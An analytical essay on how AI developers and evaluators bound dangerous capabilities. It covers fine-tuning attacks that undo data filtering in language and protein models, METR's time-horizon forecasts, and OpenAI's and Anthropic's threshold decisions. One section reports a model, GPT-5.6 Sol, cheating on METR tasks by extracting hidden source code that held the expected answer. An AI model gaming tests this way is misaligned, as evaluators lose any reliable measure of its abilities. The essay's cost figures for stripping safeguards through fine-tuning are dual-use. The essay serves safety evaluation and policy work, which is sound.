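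The computing for one of these runs is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that it costs about $50, while a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts it at about $200. The estimates may differ because O'Brien's statement that the attacks took 17 hours on two H200 chips could mean all four runs or each one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes more generally that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

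Data may cost far more than compute. WMDP's papers and questions cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that good material on a truly dangerous subject would be even harder to collect. Their fine-tuning run went through the same papers twice, so a much longer run would need new papers or more repetition. A budget stated only in tokens leaves out the cost of finding the texts, and that cost might be what stops a poorly funded attacker.

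The limit also has little bearing on a builder who can choose another model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which anyone can download, scores 46% on the stricter version of WMDP-Bio, ten percentage points above O'Brien's unfiltered model.

### Tests on other filtered models

EleutherAI published its models and invited other researchers to attack them. Outside tests matter because a safeguard's designers may unintentionally choose attacks that it handles well. Such tests are still rare before a model's release. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release.

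Two studies from autumn 2026 trained their own filtered models, so they test the general approach but not O'Brien's models. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters. It compared filtering alone with two additions: an unlearning method applied after training, and suppression, which repeatedly pushed the model away from predicting medical text correctly during the main training.

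Glarou and Jaggi measured loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text it took to lower each model's loss on such text to the unfiltered model's. For each model, they used the training settings that reached that loss fastest.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
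| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At 521 million parameters, unlearning hurt the model's answers on medical tests slightly more than suppression did before fine-tuning, but the unlearned model recovered with a tenth as much text. At the largest size, recovery took about 20 times as much text after suppression as after filtering alone, but the amount needed, 2.09 million tokens, is still very little.

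Filtering alone withstood only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning here, but more than 305 million in O'Brien's study. The two studies used different models, subjects and filters, but the choice of measure probably matters a great deal too. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found a similar split in Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had filtered certain viruses out of its training data. Its predictions of viral sequences improved sharply within 100 steps of fine-tuning, while its ability to predict one biological trait barely changed. (The paper also suggests that filtering had left some of that ability in place.) A limit measured in loss can therefore be much too low or too high for the ability that people care about.

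Maiwald and colleagues, some of them also from AISI, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict the building blocks of proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins and compared each with an unfiltered model of the same size. Models of every size recovered almost all of their lost performance. The largest needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations), or $47 to $79 of chip time. The next largest, with 650 million parameters, needed 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs.

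The amount of computation needed also depended on which proteins they tested. At 650 million parameters, recovering the proteins of viruses they class as pathogens of concern took less than half as much computation as recovering those of a larger group, mainly viruses that infect bacteria. An average over all viruses could hide how little computation it takes to recover the most worrying proteins.

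Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that 50 steps of fine-tuning, which took less than an hour on one H100, brought back an ability that filtering was meant to keep out of Evo 2. That is good evidence that the filter is weak. But as Maiwald and colleagues say of another study of Evo 2, nobody knows how well the model would have done without filtering, so the rise in its score doesn't show how much of the lost ability returned.

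### Where a recovery curve ends

A recovery curve plots a model's score against the amount of fine-tuning, with the unfiltered model's score as the level to reach. It shows more than testing only before and after fine-tuning, which is why *TamperTest*, a framework for fine-tuning tests, monitors models throughout. But the curve covers only the fine-tuning budgets that someone has tested.

As an invented example, suppose an unfiltered model scores 45% on a test and a filtered model starts at 26%. A tester fine-tunes the filtered model on up to 300 million tokens. She then fits two formulas to the scores, where t is the number of tokens in millions:

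- steady gains: 30 + 3 log₂(t/50), which adds three points each time the budget doubles
- levelling off: 40 − 14e^(−t/149), which never rises above 40

| Tokens (millions) | Measured score | Steady gains | Levelling off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 33 | 33.0 | 32.8 |
| 200 | 36 | 36.0 | 36.3 |
| 300 | 38 | 37.8 | 38.1 |
| 1,600 | not tested | 45.0 | 40.0 |

Both formulas fit every measurement to within half a point, but the first predicts that the model recovers fully at 1.6 billion tokens and the second predicts that it never does. The tester can't tell from the data which is right, so she should not use either to extrapolate beyond the measurements. She can report that the model reached 38% after 300 million tokens with these texts and settings, recovering 12 of the 19 points it lacked.

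Even at 300 million tokens, 38% is a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve. If another tester reaches 41% with different settings and only 100 million tokens, the first curve was correct for its settings, but better settings existed. If many testers try a wide range of settings and none gets above 38%, that limit becomes more believable for up to 300 million tokens, but their results still don't show what 1.6 billion tokens would achieve.

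The end of such a curve can be mistaken for the point of recovery. Maiwald and colleagues write that recovering the performance that O'Brien's filter removed takes up to 305 million tokens, but EleutherAI says that the filtered models were still behind at that point. The number of tokens needed for full recovery is therefore unknown.

Maiwald's largest protein model shows the opposite danger, which is stopping a test too early. Its recovery took roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. A tester who stopped at 305 million tokens would have found that it still performed worse than the unfiltered model and could have reported that it resisted fine-tuning, although less than $80 of computing was enough to undo the filter.

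## How are decisions made when no upper bound is available?

A company has to decide what to do with a new model even though the tests cover only the routes and budgets that someone tried. It can release the model because the model's scores are far below the dangerous level. It can treat the model as dangerous, and protect it accordingly, until there is good evidence to the contrary. Or it can stop development because nobody can show that the model can't cause the harm.

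### A low score and a wide margin

Relying on a low score works best for a weak model. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that they think is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they say dangerous improvements after release, such as better scaffolds, are hard to rule out, so a developer has to show that the safety margin is large.

To measure the margin, testers design easier versions of the dangerous task. For example, if the danger is a cyberattack that the model carries out alone on a real target, they might give it a series of simpler hacking problems. The margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest problem the model can solve and the real attack.

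A developer who keeps control of the weights can accept a smaller margin by watching for better scaffolds and withdrawing the model if necessary. Clymer and colleagues also expect the approach to stop working as models improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably already have some of the dangerous abilities, which would leave no margin to measure.

The UK AI Security Institute's template shows how to build such an argument for cyberattacks:

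1. Divide the overall danger into risk models, each with an attacker, a method of attack and a target. One example is an attacker with technical skills but no security expertise, who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
2. For the easiest of these, choose capture-the-flag tasks that the model would have to be able to do.
3. Test the model on those tasks, and explain why the tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

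Testers can concentrate on the easiest attacks because a model that fails at those will very probably fail at harder ones. This assumes attacks that are easy for people are also easy for the model, which may not be true.

The AI Security Institute warns that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 75 out of 100. If a model scores 20, the conclusion is wrong only if the test missed at least 55 points of ability or someone set the threshold much too high. If it scores 65, an error of 10 points is enough to make the conclusion wrong. For more capable models, the institute expects developers to need additional arguments, such as evidence that their safeguards prevent misuse.

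### METR's forecast for OpenAI's models

A margin can also allow for models that don't exist yet. In November 2025 METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two dangers, that AI systems would make AI researchers more than ten times as fast and that they would acquire and defend enough resources to operate independently of people. METR had already concluded that an improvement on GPT-5 no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to either.

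For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked six months ahead:

1. It measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's horizon had been 2 hours 17 minutes, so the increase was in line with the trend.
2. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, and extended the growth of recent years to April 2026.
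3. It repeated the calculation with many resampled versions of the data and took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought that most other ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours.
4. It judged that a model with a horizon of 20 hours would still be unlikely to cause either danger.

METR then checked how far two choices in its scoring could have lowered the result:

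| Change to the scoring | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven tasks that METR considered faulty | 3 h 28 min |
| Count successful cheating as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Make both changes | about 5 h 15 min |

The confidence interval for the last row runs from 2 to 17.4 hours. One doubling from 17.4 hours over the next six months would have passed 20 hours. But the 17.4-hour figure is the top of a wide interval and depends on two generous scoring choices, so METR had some reason to call it far from concerning. The scaffold seemed to matter at least as much as the scoring. With OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour, although it could not use exactly the same tasks.

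METR gives reasons for step 4, which is a judgement about the world. AI agents did worse in messy real settings than on METR's tasks. Some could complete hour-long programming tasks but made disastrous mistakes when running a vending machine. METR also reasoned that making researchers ten times as fast would require automating almost all of the engineering work, because checking a model's code often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it.

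METR's conclusion also depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not independently checked. For example, OpenAI said that it had shared every technique it knew that would greatly improve the model's performance, and that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities. METR acknowledged that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computation could break the trend.

The forecast covered only OpenAI, so a result for Anthropic cannot refute it. METR tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2026, and according to The Decoder it was the first model to measure above 16 hours. METR had revised its set of tasks by then, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the result does show that a regulator could not have used this margin for the whole industry.

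### When the measurement itself fails

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
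| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for comparing models but is the least cautious choice for setting an upper bound. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, and there is no way to tell from the run. Even without the cheating, the tasks would have been a poor guide to an upper bound, because only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more.

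METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research.

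This argument uses a comparison between Sol and earlier models instead of a margin measured on Sol. It is fairly convincing if the earlier models were far from automating research and Sol is only slightly better. But Wallace and colleagues' warning about small steps applies here, so a developer would need to regularly check some direct evidence of how far away the threshold is.

Outsiders also can't fully check the comparison, because METR did not publish the scores it received. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says that it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, according to METR's review.

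METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce and share more of this evidence, including an analysis of how much AI is speeding up progress inside the company. This analysis would measure the feared effect more directly than a test of software tasks, but would detect it only once it had begun.

### Acting as if the model were dangerous

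A developer who can't rule out a dangerous ability can assume that the model has it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with biological weapons to require its third level of protection, ASL-3, so it released the model with those safeguards. This policy works best when safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm and the developer can relax them if later evidence is reassuring.

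OpenAI took the same approach to cyberattacks with GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help.
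- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI based the announcement on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments, but published no scores with it. Without waiting for a firmer result, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for dangerous actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

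By 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was referring to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September it announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra did. It gave three main pieces of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.
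- During that second test, it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- In tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

All three are lower bounds, which are enough to show that a model *has* an ability. The published examples still fall short of the "many" in the first condition, since OpenAI describes in detail only attacks on browser software and one operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence together.

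Although Astra had been called dangerous, OpenAI released it because it decided that the model's safeguards reduced the risk enough. At first, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests from people using jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards, including automatic filters on the conversation and later searches for misuse, have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

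A precautionary label therefore replaces one unbounded search with another. OpenAI has to show that nobody can get past the safeguards, instead of showing that nobody can build an attack with the unrestricted model. Clymer and colleagues explain that this control argument has the same structure as an inability argument, and again includes a red team that has to think of the best strategies. The advantage is that repairing or strengthening a safeguard after someone gets past it is usually easier than removing an ability from a model.

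### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons

Anthropic published a different kind of decision on the same day that OpenAI designated Astra. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and kept its existing biological safeguards.

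Anthropic had already expressed this doubt in June, when it placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers with plenty of resources. In July, Anthropic again treated a new model, Claude Opus 5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

OpenAI was unsure whether Astra had reached Critical and acted as if it might have, while Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2 and concluded that it had not. Anthropic's choice was less risky than it sounds, because the CB-1 safeguards were already in place. It is also easier to show that a model has crossed Critical than that it has crossed CB-2. OpenAI could let Astra break into a browser on its own computers, but nobody can safely test whether a model can develop a new weapon by having it develop one.

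Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a small number of experts who worked with the model and judged how helpful it was. It also used automated tests, at least one of which had a modest budget. In a task on designing RNA sequences, the model could use up to a million tokens, which cost about $50, while people could spend two to three hours. Ten times as many tokens would have cost about $500 per attempt. Larger token budgets have helped a lot on other kinds of task, so this would have been a cheap way to make a low score more convincing.

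The definition of CB-2 had also changed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety rules, previously described the danger as a model that would significantly help attackers create new weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that version 3.3 of the policy counts only help that replaces scarce human expertise. He considers this threshold strictly harder to reach and objects that experts may not be the only bottleneck. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is close to the old wording, so the same test results might have put the model above the old threshold.

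### Stopping because nobody can show inability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a model's failure on tests can't by itself give an upper bound, so they propose a stricter approach. Developers who rely on tests would have to publish and justify each assumption behind those tests, and outside experts would review the justifications. Regulators would stop development if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate.

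For an existing model, Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions:

- The testers have considered every way in which the system could cause harm.
- If the system fails a proxy task, it can't do the dangerous task either.
- The testers have brought out the system's full ability.

They list seven more for future models. One is that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for testers to catch them. If both appear after the same increase in training computation, a developer who waits for the warning signs will already have built the dangerous model.

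The case for this policy is strongest when a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible. A failed test provides little reassurance if the developer can't explain why it would have succeeded on a dangerous model. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even if the policy gave no one the power to stop development, because outsiders could see which ones are weak.

But the rule might stop almost everything. Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers may be able to justify their assumptions about human attackers, but they currently see no way to justify the third assumption for a model acting on its own. Under a literal reading, no score would be low enough to satisfy the rule.

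Barnett and Thiergart partly avoid this by applying the strict standard to "high-risk" systems, for which the assumptions must hold "with very high probability". They don't say what probability would be high enough. Someone also has to decide which systems are high-risk, and the obvious evidence that a model like GPT-2 is not high-risk is a low score with a wide margin.

Another objection is that a developer can rely on safeguards instead, as OpenAI did with Astra. But testers then have to assume that they found the best ways around the safeguards too.

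Clymer and colleagues suggest a milder way to challenge weak assumptions. A separate group of experts would write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and regulators would compare it with the developer's safety case. They take the idea from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry criticised safety cases for directing attention away from possible failures. Regulators could still allow development when the evidence on both sides was uncertain.

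### How hard testers have to try

Any rule that depends on test results also has to specify how much effort testers should make. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set an explicit budget. A model counted as dangerous if it had certain abilities immediately or could gain them through further training that cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

A budget set as a percentage of training compute is easy to check, but it depends on the developer's spending rather than the attacker's. OpenAI's gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, so 1% would be 21,000 hours, or about $63,000 at $3 an hour. That is 2,100 times the budget in Rank and colleagues' study. But Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with at least $1 million for computing, about 16 times what the 1% rule would cover.

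Anthropic's October 2024 version instead called for testing what researchers could get from the model with resources like a realistic attacker's, including scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, explains that version 3.0, from February 2026, puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This suits models that have reached the top of many tests, but it gives outsiders fewer fixed criteria for disputing the assessment.

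OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also aimed to estimate everything that the attacker in a given scenario could get out of the model. Testers were to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best available scaffolds, and to add fine-tuning if OpenAI planned to publish the weights.

Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must use state-of-the-art elicitation and match what realistic attackers could do. The code also requires a safety margin for abilities the tests missed, but doesn't set its size. A "state-of-the-art" standard has the advantage of rising as methods improve, but it gives little guidance on how long testers should keep going. Two companies could both use the best current scaffold, and one could allow a hundred times as many tokens as the other.

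These rules mostly describe ways to get the model itself to perform better. A tester could follow them carefully without asking the model to write a separate program or train another model for the job.

### One score and three decisions

Two developers who agree on a test result may still reasonably make different decisions. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators set lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes, as aviation regulators do.

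Suppose a model scores 45 on a test where 75 would be dangerous. After allowing for what the test may have missed, the developer estimates a 2% chance that someone builds something dangerous with the unprotected model. Safeguards would cost $10 million and reduce that chance by 90%. Stopping would cost $50 million in lost business and remove the risk from this model. The table shows the expected total cost of each choice, including the harm.

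| Harm if someone succeeds | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | $2 million | $10.2 million | $50 million |
| $2 billion | $40 million | $14 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $210 million | $50 million |

The score is 45 in all three rows, but the cheapest choice is to release the model unchanged in the first row, add safeguards in the second and stop in the third.

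The estimate of 2% matters as much as the size of the harm. If a much wider margin let the developer justify 0.02%, releasing the model with safeguards would cost $12 million even with $100 billion at stake, while stopping would still cost $50 million. But the score alone doesn't determine which estimate is right, and a developer who wants to release the model has an incentive to choose the lower one.

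Competition can also make stopping the worse choice in the third row, but only if stopping makes a rival more likely to release a similar model without safeguards. If the rival will release it whatever happens, its harm adds the same amount to every choice. If the expected harm from such a release is $2 billion, an increase of 8 percentage points in its probability would cancel the $160 million advantage of stopping over releasing with safeguards. A rule that stopped both companies would avoid that problem, which is one reason Barnett and Thiergart address their proposal to regulators.
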